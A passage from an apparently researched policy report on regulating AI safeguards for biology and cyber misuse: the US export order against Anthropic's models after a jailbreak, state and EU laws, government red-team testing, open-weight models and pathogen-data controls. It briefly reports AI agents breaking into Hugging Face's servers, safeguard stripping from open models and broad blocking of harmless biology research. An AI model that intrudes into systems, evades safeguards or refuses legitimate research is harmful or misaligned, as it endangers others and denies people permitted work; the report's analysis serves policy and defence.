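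The government later got round this problem for Mythos 5 by approving organisations instead of individuals. On 26 June it let more than 100 US institutions use the model again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). That worked for a model with few customers, but Fable 5 was open to the public, and the letter didn't mention it.

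### Would the same standard stop every release?

Anthropic argued that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and that narrow jailbreaks exist for every safeguard in the industry. It said that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, that standard "would essentially halt all new model deployments". It later reported that several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same software weaknesses. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

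Anthropic ran those tests itself, but it also shared the Amazon report with Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security. After reading it, she told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the research. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending computer systems normally ask.

In response, an unnamed government official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos. The official said any model at least as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration before release. On this view, a narrow jailbreak would justify a recall only for the most capable models.

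Anthropic was measuring what the jailbreak had produced, while officials were worried about what else the model could do without its safeguards. Sacks said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon", and officials told Fox Business that it gave access to the stronger model's full cyber abilities. If they were right, the comparison with weaker models would be much less reassuring. But the government published no evidence for the claim, and the public evidence favours Anthropic.

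The official's answer also leaves part of Anthropic's objection unanswered. Other companies' models will also have narrow jailbreaks as they reach the level of Mythos, and the government had not said how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a recall. On the day Mythos 5 returned to some users, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners the government had approved.

### The terms on which access returned

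Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. In its letter, it based the decision on Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Commerce reserved the right to require licences again if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed, according to Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

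For its part, Anthropic said it will let government testers examine a model and its safeguards before release if the model is significantly more capable in areas relevant to national security. It also promised staff and computing power for joint research, and help in developing a voluntary standard for the industry. No statute requires these promises, but Anthropic would find them hard to abandon because the government can bring the licence requirement back. It is less clear how many future models the promises cover. *Fable 6 The Return of the King*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that only releases with plausible risks would need to go through the government.

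Anthropic also trained a new classifier with the government's help, though it still considered the technique in Amazon's report a minor problem. The classifier blocks that technique more than 99% of the time, by Anthropic's count, but flags more harmless requests during routine programming.

### A fast order without a published standard

The government imposed a worldwide restriction about a day after Amazon's warning. Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, gives the best case for such speed, which is that officials can stop the export first and settle the technical dispute afterwards. Anthropic could restore access, but nobody could take back what an attacker had already learned. That justifies a short emergency stop. But this order, which lasted 18 days, applied "until further notice" and, like the pauses in gain-of-function research, had no expiry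 date.

Commerce had published no standard for when a jailbreak justifies an export order, and it did not publish this order either. The public could read it only because Bloomberg obtained a copy and printed it on 16 June. Two days later, four members of Congress from both parties wrote to Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had tested other models in the same way, what would persuade it to lift the restriction, and whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before the government identifies a technology to control.

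Without a standard, it was hard to rule out a political motive. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute over military uses of its models. Sacks denied any connection, but Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Amodei himself had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, and Anthropic objected to how officials had used such a power. It wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

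Anthropic conceded that the industry had no agreed way to rate jailbreaks either. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale that scores how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily they could find it. With a public version of this scale, both sides could have argued about how serious the jailbreak was, and not only about Amodei's attitude. But if only the companies write the scale, they will decide when the government should act against them.

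Outsiders cannot easily judge the evidence because the government kept its technical findings private. Anthropic says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the department's own testers thought highly of safeguards the department had overruled.

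Before the order, Anthropic could reply only in hurried calls about a threat that, by its account, officials would not describe. The formal letter gave a legal ground but not the facts behind it. The two sides began meeting daily only after the shutdown, and they worked out a solution in those meetings.

The order also hurt people who had no part in the dispute. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift it. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5, and politicians elsewhere in Europe called for less dependence on American AI. Rozenshtein warned that restricting Anthropic's foreign staff might keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned Nolan's readers that developers might also become less willing to tell the government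 what their models can do.

### Using the same power on biology safeguards

Commerce might have a stronger legal basis in a biology case. Just Security explains that the 2018 act lets the department send "is informed" letters about activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction, which include biological weapons. An answer that helped someone produce a controlled pathogen would also be closer to the technical information that export law has long covered. The government would still have to show that remote access to a model is an export.

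A technical dispute over a biology jailbreak would probably be harder to settle. Anthropic could give the same programming task to weaker models and see whether their code worked. Biology allows no such direct test, so officials and the company would have to rely more on expert opinion. The government might also hold intelligence that it could not show to the company.

Commerce can use an export order to stop people from getting a model's answers, but not to make a developer answer a cancer researcher's question. A developer that fears another sudden order has a reason to block more borderline requests, as Anthropic did with programming requests in June. This kind of public control would not help biologists who already thought the block on Fable 5 was too broad.

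## Laws and public testing of AI developers' safeguards

The Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 without a published standard. The European Union and three US states have written rules in advance, but these let each developer set its own limits on dangerous help, including help with biological weapons. The developer must publish those limits, follow them and, in Illinois, pay an outsider to check. None of these laws specifies which biology questions a developer must refuse or caps how many harmless ones it may block.

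### The four laws

California passed the first of the state laws, SB 53. Its governor signed it on 29 September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York then amended its RAISE Act to follow California's pattern. Illinois became the third state to follow it in July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315 (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)). The resemblance is partly deliberate. Illinois legislators wanted a "de facto" national standard, as industry lobbyists had urged, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, and the state's Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5.

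The EU's AI Act of 2024 is broader, but its rules for the most powerful general-purpose models work in a similar way. The Act requires developers to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it obeys the Act. By August 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had signed the whole Code, xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta had refused to sign.

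The table compares the four laws. The New York column describes the amended act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives most of the details about the state laws.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; the main duties fall on those with revenue over $500 million a year | Same as California | Same as California |
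| What they must assess | Systemic risks; the Code names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Catastrophic risk, including "expert-level assistance" with a biological weapon | Same as California | Same as California |
| Who checks | The European Commission's AI Office; under the Code, usually outside evaluators too | State emergency office receives reports; no compulsory audit | State regulator receives reports; no compulsory audit | Independent auditor every year; state emergency agency and attorney general receive the report |
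| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| When it applies | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026; older models have until August 2027 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration from January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |

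Both thresholds are measured in training operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs to train a model, and the EU threshold is one-tenth of the American one. The penalties differ even more. A developer with revenue of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million in the EU, but at most $1 million for a violation in California, which might be less than the cost of the neglected safeguard.

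### What counts as biological danger

The three state laws share a definition of catastrophic risk, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces. The definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. In biology, it applies only if the model contributes by "providing expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a weapon.

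The definition excludes information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. The law therefore doesn't cover a question about mitochondria, which any textbook answers. Harder cases depend on what "substantially similar" means. Zhang and colleagues suspected that much of AI's advantage in their study came from finding and sorting published knowledge. Each fact in a model's answer might be public even if the assembled, tailored plan is not. The text doesn't make clear whether such an answer is exempt, so a developer could argue that it is and a state attorney general could argue that it isn't.

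The definition also concerns the risk from a model as a whole, so an engineer cannot use it to decide whether a classifier should block a question about viral proteins. Even a developer that fully accepts the definition must still decide for itself how to weigh possible misuse against blocked research.

The EU Code is more detailed, but it also doesn't specify which questions a model should answer. Developers who follow it consider whether a model significantly lowers the barriers to making or using such weapons, or significantly increases the harm they could do. Its examples of safeguards include filtering the training data, filtering requests and answers, training the model to refuse, and limiting access to vetted users. Anthropic's classifier and OpenAI's trusted access both fit these examples. A much looser classifier would also fit if the developer could show the AI Office that the remaining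 risk was acceptable.

### How a company's own rule becomes binding

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that describes how it sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, which safeguards it applies and how it uses outside assessors. This lets a state enforce policies that were voluntary, such as the thresholds Anthropic and OpenAI wrote for biological weapons. The law also prohibits a developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

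The developer can still change its framework without the state's permission, but it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If a company's framework contained a pledge to pause development, as Anthropic's policy did until February 2026, California could enforce the pledge while it remained in the framework, but the company could delete it and explain why. Publicity might deter some developers from doing so, though a company worried about its rivals would probably accept a few days of criticism.

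A developer must publish a report with each new or substantially changed model. In California, the report must include any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on the model's use, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the same duty in Illinois. A block on nearly all biology questions would seem to qualify, so a developer could not legally keep it secret. However, the developer would not have to publish how many harmless questions the block stopped or how many dangerous ones it missed. The developer can also redact a report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, if it describes the redaction and keeps the full text for five years.

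SB 53 requires "a mechanism that enables a natural person to communicate with" the developer. Anthropic's feedback button might well satisfy this, but the law gives a biologist whose question is blocked no right to a reply or a second decision. Under the Illinois act, only the attorney general can sue, so a laboratory could not itself take a violation to court.

Incident-reporting laws don't cover most of the failures of biology safeguards so far. California's definition of a "critical safety incident" mostly requires harm, such as injuries after someone steals a model or after a catastrophic risk comes to pass. The main exception is a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. Jailbreaking a biology classifier and getting a dangerous answer doesn't count as an incident unless somebody is hurt. Anthropic would probably not have had to report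 the contractor conversations it ran without biology filters, since it found no clear misuse in them. Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. They have 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

California's legislators wrote in the act that they chose transparency because major developers had already begun to publish safety frameworks, but not all of them reported enough for the public to rely on. The legislators also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies. But the state could have required developers to measure how often their safeguards block harmless questions, without listing any forbidden ones. As the laws stand, a developer can be fined for misleading the public about danger but not for blocking thousands of harmless questions, so it has a legal reason to err towards caution.

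### The Illinois audit

From January 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. No earlier US law requires this. The auditor must have access to technical experts in the safety of advanced models, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor but cannot make payment depend on the result.

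Auditors will see the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act, along with any other material they reasonably need. The developer may restrict copying and note-taking, or require auditors to work on its premises. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, and must send a redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and attorney general, so the state relies on the auditor for anything the developer removes.

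The auditor mainly assesses whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act. A company that set a poor threshold for biological weapons and followed it could pass. The audit would be more useful against a company that promised a biology classifier but didn't run it on some of its traffic. The audit would also examine whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority.

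Latham & Watkins expect few auditors to qualify at first, because financial auditors may know little about AI safety and AI researchers may lack audit experience or independence. The shortage will probably be worse in biology, because commercial ties to developers may rule out some of the few organisations that specialise in it.

### Public testing by agreement

Britain and the United States also have public bodies that run their own tests on models. The UK's AI Security Institute has roughly 100 employees, some of them from the intelligence agencies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Its testers attack a model's safeguards and tell the company what they find, and the company tries to fix the problem and reports back. In one test, the team took about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model.

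The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, works voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each described giving CAISI and its British counterpart early versions of safeguards, as well as models with some protections removed. This lets testers examine one layer of protection at a time, which an ordinary user can't do. OpenAI said the British team had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses while testing its safeguards against biological misuse.

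According to the British institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, its testers had found weaknesses in every system they examined. They needed about ten minutes to find a general jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, but more than seven hours in another released six months later. Safeguards can therefore improve quickly, though seven hours is not long for a determined attacker with the right skills.

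CAISI has apparently published nothing comparable on the biology safeguards of American models. The public knows of its praise for Fable 5's safeguards only from Anthropic. Neither institute appears to have published how often a developer's biology classifier blocks harmless questions. Their testers look for ways through a safeguard, so a classifier that blocked every biology question would do very well in their tests. To find out how much a classifier hinders researchers, an institute would also have to test it on a large set of ordinary scientific questions.

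Neither CAISI nor the British institute can stop a release on its own authority. The British institute has no statutory power to demand a model, so it depends on companies' cooperation. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a government review of new frontier models, but Latham & Watkins describe the review as voluntary. CAISI's findings may have more influence in practice, because its parent department used an export order to take Fable 5 offline that same month. Developers know that a bad result could reach officials with such powers.

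The European Commission has the clearest legal power to test AI developers' safeguards. Under the AI Act, it can demand information and seek access to a model so that it or independent experts can evaluate it. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can ask the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the EU market, and it can fine a developer that doesn't comply. American AI developers face looser testing than DNA suppliers, whose screening software NIST must verify under the November policy. American biologists' grants don't depend on whether CAISI has tested an AI model's classifier.

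An Illinois bill separate from SB 315 would have treated developers as complying with one of its duties if they let a federal agency evaluate their models, including for biological risks, according to the Illinois General Assembly's text. Developers could also have complied by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements of the EU Code.

### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

The AI Biosecurity Lab that the British government announced in October 2026 will have £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies will contribute in kind rather than in cash, according to the government's announcement, carried in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing power and model credits, along with access through its Rosalind Biodefense programme. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, vetted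 access and technical support.

The lab can spend the credits only on the companies' own models, according to WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). If the companies value the credits at their usual prices, the gift costs them less than £200 million. It also gives British scientists a reason to build their tools on those models. The credits are still valuable to the lab because most biologists struggle to get this kind of access at all. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that builds AI models for biology, will also contribute expertise and tools.

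How the companies' credits affect the lab's independence depends on what the lab does. Its first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and speed up vaccines and treatments. The AI Security Institute, not the lab, remains responsible for judging whether Anthropic's classifier or OpenAI's vetting is good enough, and it receives another £120 million in the same package (Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*). The credits therefore don't fund independent tests of the companies' own safeguards, and they don't necessarily compromise those tests.

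The lab's scientists will be among the people best placed to notice when a safeguard blocks useful defensive work or lets something dangerous through. But they may hesitate to say so publicly if their research depends on OpenAI's credits and permission. OpenAI's ordinary terms for biologists let it end access at its sole discretion, and the government has apparently not said whether the lab negotiated more secure access.

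The government describes the lab as an independent non-profit organisation. A scientific advisory committee will draw its members from universities, industry and charities, but the government had not named them when it announced the lab. The government and the companies also have close ties. Matt Clifford, who welcomed the lab on Anthropic's behalf, used to be the Prime Minister's AI adviser (Reid, 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*). That is not evidence of improper influence, but it is a reason to publish the terms of the companies' contributions and to let the lab's scientists criticise the models they use.

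### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and deployment in areas "like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An internal team is to check that these controls work, followed by an independent auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent directors then receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

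Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies will meet to set standards themselves. The accord doesn't create a common auditor or a single way of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out.

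President Biden had secured similar voluntary promises from seven companies in 2023. O'Brien and Miller reported then that some called for outside oversight without naming who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The new accord, three years later, does not name them either. It adds the board committee, and it covers Meta, which had refused to sign the EU Code. But it contains less on biology than the state laws do. It lists biosecurity as a subject to monitor but sets no threshold, and its four layers include no duty to publish the results. An evaluator could therefore tell a company's directors that its biology classifier was failing, or that it was blocking most harmless research, without the public ever learning of it.

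The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress codified them, the accord's outside checks would resemble the Illinois audit.

### Congress and the state laws

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by 2 December 2026, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). Much of the argument was about pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a second attempt to block state laws, in a defence bill, also failed (Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026)).

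The administration then tried to limit state laws without Congress. An executive order in December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules could override some of them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute. They can still discourage a state from acting. In February 2026 the White House wrote to a Utah senator that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill much like California's. The Utah bill then died in the state's Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). Seven months after the letter, the White House asked companies to adopt some of the same kinds of control voluntarily.

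The leading federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July 2026. It grew out of a draft they released in June, which would have subjected large developers to an audit every six months and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The draft would also have made CAISI a statutory body, given it $300 million over three years, and had it certify the auditors. Illinois instead leaves developers to find an auditor who meets the conditions in its act. The FRONTIER Act keeps the idea of licensed outside reviewers, along with published risk plans and incident reports, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

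As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. Supporters of a single standard argue that companies should not have to follow different rules in 50 states. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, replied that the three-year freeze then under discussion was "a lifetime in AI" (Keith). Four versions of Anthropic's strongest model line appeared between April and September 2026, so a freeze could outlast several changes in what models can do in biology.

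On 19 November, after the Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill. It would override only weaker state laws and let stricter ones stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), though she had not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes. Under the revised bill, the Illinois audit would probably survive if the federal one were weaker.

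A state's power to protect researchers from excessive blocking would be less certain. A duty to publish false-positive rates might count as risk transparency, and a court would then have to decide whether a rule that helps biologists get answers is "more protective" than the federal one. A direct limit on how many harmless questions a developer may block seems to fall outside all three areas. No state has passed such a limit, and the outlines of the federal bill don't include one.

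## Open-weight models and pathogen data

A law can hold a developer to its promises about a biology classifier, but once people have downloaded an open-weight model, nobody decides question by question what it may answer. The developer can't take the model back, and an export order like the one against Fable 5 would leave every existing copy working. Anyone who wants to limit what the model can answer has to do so before release, or earlier, when scientists publish the data that models learn from.

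### RAND's tests of open models

In 2026, Steph Guerra and her colleagues at RAND tested several open-weight models. She told a RAND interviewer that the models were "quite comparable" in capability to the leading ones, and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". In her view, many capable actors could obtain a strong open model and remove its refusals.

Guerra gave no scores, so it is hard to know how close "comparable" is. Her point about safeguards is well supported. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* counted more than 8,000 listings for altered models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing AI models.

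She also warned against reading too much into the result, because getting information from a model is only a small step towards an attack. Hosted models, which run on the developer's computers, can be jailbroken too, but the developer can fix a known jailbreak for every user at once, as Anthropic did in June.

### How long a hosted model's limit matters

*The Open-Weight Problem*, a March 2026 essay, put open models roughly three months behind closed ones. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, put the performance gap at about 15%, which doesn't convert directly into months.

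If open models take three months to catch up, one with about the general ability of Fable 5 could have appeared around 9 September 2026. Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions until 7 August and announced its first vetted life scientists on 27 August. Approved biologists would then have had about two weeks with the less restricted model before anyone could download a similar model. But the three-month estimate is for general ability, and open models could take more or less time to catch up in biology.

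The limit still has some use when the lag is short, because the best hosted models stay ahead and each new release gives the developer a new lead to protect. For any particular ability, however, the limit only delays access, and its value depends on what others do in the meantime. DNA suppliers are the next barrier, and they don't have to meet all the terms of the November screening policy until October 2027.

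A block on a hosted model hinders every honest biologist who uses it, and this doesn't change as open models catch up. But once attackers can get the same help from a downloaded model, the block stops only those who don't bother to switch. A developer that justifies a block by what people "could not find anywhere else", as Anthropic did, ought to check regularly whether they still can't find it elsewhere.

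### Who decides on a release

At present the developer decides. OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss in July 2025 to run more safety tests. Its researchers trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology, to see what a determined attacker might produce. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) reported that this version did worse than OpenAI's hosted model o3, which the company had placed below its High threshold. They thought gpt-oss might add marginally to what open models could already do in biology. OpenAI then released it. But o3 had outscored most virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, so a model below the High threshold could still answer many virology questions correctly.

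Özcan and colleagues called this approach sensible but objected that it relied on a "moving target" and had no outside oversight. Each release raises the baseline for the next one, so small increases in danger from several developers could add up to a large one. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the paper's criteria for testing, and most met none.

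A public body could require such tests or forbid some releases. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They conceded that the risks were "real and distinct" but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. For example, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, safeguards on leading closed models blocked some of the investigators' work, so Hugging Face used open models instead. A biologist whom Fable 5 wrongly blocks can also switch to an open model without asking permission.

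Anthropic didn't sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote days later that open weights were at least as likely to hinder work on safeguards as to help it, according to CBS News. Both sides had money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

A ban in one country would also not apply to developers in other countries. The Chinese company Moonshot says its open model Kimi K3 still trails the best American models overall but beats Fable 5 at rebuilding software from scratch. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes grades of release between fully open and fully closed, but developers have no common standard for choosing among them.

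### Models trained on sequences

People can also download biological design models, which learn from DNA, RNA or protein sequences instead of text. A DNA model learns which letter of the genetic code is likely to come next, much as a language model does with words. Scientists use these models to predict what a mutation will do or to propose new sequences. RAND's 2026 podcast *Biosecurity in the AI Era* describes an experiment in which such models designed entirely new viruses that infected bacteria, not people.

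Using a design model well takes expertise, but chatbots may reduce how much is needed. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that AI agents built on language models could manage the first steps in using such tools. They recommended further tests of whether agents can carry out design work.

Refusal training is poorly suited to design models, so some developers have instead limited what their models learn. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight DNA model, left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, other animals and plants, out of its training data. Those of ESM3, a protein model, left out viral proteins. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, both models then did noticeably worse on tests involving the excluded viruses.

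The effect of leaving out data may not last once other people have the model. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found that Evo 2 regained its missing ability quickly and cheaply in some cases and less easily in others. They concluded that leaving out data is not enough on its own. Several of them worked at Scale AI or SecureBio, which also produced much of the evidence on chatbots.

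Leaving out data also hampers scientific research. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) warned that developers may have to exclude large amounts of it, while the most competitive AI systems learn from all available data. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told Axios that no expert-backed guidance exists on which data matter, so some developers leave out viral data as a best guess.

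A developer could instead keep the model on its own computers and vet the users. In January 2026, NTI proposed this kind of managed access for biological design tools, with stricter terms for riskier ones. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary on the plan, questions whether academic developers have the money to maintain such a system or much incentive to adopt it. A university group that publishes a model and moves on to its next project has no staff to check applicants.

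### The proposal to restrict new pathogen data

A developer's decision to leave viral data out of training protects little if anyone can download the same data and train the model further. The decision then rests with whoever holds the data. Guerra told Axios that drug and biotech companies already restrict access to much of their data because it is proprietary, and that she was more concerned about open tools and data from universities and research institutes (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026). US pathogen law doesn't help here, because the Select Agent Program controls who may possess a listed pathogen but not who may read its genetic sequence, and many of these sequences are in public databases (Judd, 2026).

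At a conference for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar meeting, more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data. A smaller group, including Pannu and the law professor Doni Bloomfield, published a proposal in *Science* in February 2026 for restricting some new pathogen data. In a companion paper, Bloomfield and colleagues divide the data into five levels according to what an AI model could learn from them.

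| Level | Data, in general terms | Who could use them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | Anyone |
| 1 | Basic genetic and structural data on viruses that infect eukaryotes | Users with managed access, whose activity the provider logs |
| 2 | Data on traits such as host range, for viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with an accredited identity |
| 3 | Data on traits such as spread and severity, for viruses likely to infect people | Users with approval for a particular use, in a secure research environment |
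| 4 | Data on variants more dangerous than the known natural strains, for viruses that could cause human pandemics | Users screened in advance, in a secure research environment with closer monitoring |

Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write the rules. Scientists would classify their own projects before collecting any data, and an institutional or regional committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline. The board would review the most worrying kinds of experiment itself. A scientist who disagreed could appeal to an independent body. The rules would cover privately funded research as well as research funded by government grants.

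This design avoids late intervention and the lack of a channel for sharing restricted details, two of the problems in the H5N1 dispute. It also differs from the July 2026 gain-of-function policy, which depends on funding and gives scientists no way to appeal.

Bloomfield and colleagues want objective rules that leave little room for local judgement, and they criticise older policies for asking scientists what they "reasonably anticipated". Yet they define their own four restricted levels by what a model is "reasonably anticipated" to learn from the data. They expect the board to replace these definitions with specific virus families, types of data and quantities. Until it does, two committees could classify the same project differently, as the GAO feared officials would under P3CO.

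### The comparison with health records

Scientists already accept limits on access to medical and genetic data that could identify patients. In England, researchers who use the OpenSAFELY platform send in code to run on health records and receive only results that have passed a check. Controlled access can still support a lot of research. UK Biobank holds linked genetic and health data on 500,000 people under a single access system, and researchers have used it in more than 18,000 peer-reviewed papers, according to Judd.

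According to Bloomfield and colleagues, NIH committees can take months to decide who may see human genetic data, there is little or no chance of appeal, and scientists complain that some decisions seem arbitrary. The paper therefore calls for deadlines and an appeal body. It also acknowledges that the health platforms have not had to support large AI training runs, which need far more computing power.

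### Objections

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) applies the plan to the early months of 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus openly on 10 January, before most governments had begun an emergency response. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus attached to human cells, and vaccine makers were using the data before WHO declared a pandemic in March. Much of that research might have fallen into level 3 or 4. The plan lets officials lift restrictions during an outbreak, but an expert panel would have had to recognise the emergency before anyone knew its scale.

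The essay is generally favorable to the proposal but recommends a faster way to make exceptions. One solution would be to lift the restrictions automatically when doctors report a new human disease, and let the board restore them later. That would release some dangerous data during false alarms, and nobody could recall the data afterwards.

Restricting new data might also achieve too little. The plan leaves existing data alone, and some models predict how successful a virus will be from its sequence, without the detailed experimental results that the higher levels protect. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that they would have to revise the framework if models can learn enough from sequences. They favor controlling data partly because computing is widely available, while pathogen data take money and expertise to produce. They also argue that if the most sensitive data were secure, developers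 could release more models openly, which should appeal to supporters of open science.

Researchers in poorer countries could lose the most. Many work where outbreaks begin, but rich universities can more easily arrange accredited identities and secure computing. In the *Science* article, which Newsmax quotes, Bloomfield, Pannu and their co-authors say governments should make sure researchers from "less wealthy institutions or nations" can still contribute and benefit.

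As a partial answer, the companion paper proposes a secure platform that Congress would help pay for so that small laboratories could comply. User fees would help cover its running costs. An American platform might help a small laboratory in Ohio more than one in Jakarta, which would depend on a foreign body for access, possibly to data from its own patients. The plan also needs other countries' cooperation, because one government's restrictions on a database do little for security if another government lets its scientists post the same kind of data for anyone to download.

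## The arguments for companies, public bodies and shared control

A Pathogen Data Board would give a public body control over one part of the problem, but developers would still decide what their models answer. Few people in this dispute want either companies or public bodies to make every decision. Dario Amodei, whose company blocked almost all biology questions on its own authority, wants the government to have the power to block its models. People disagree mainly about who should write the rules and who should settle objections from developers and biologists.

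### The case for leaving it to companies

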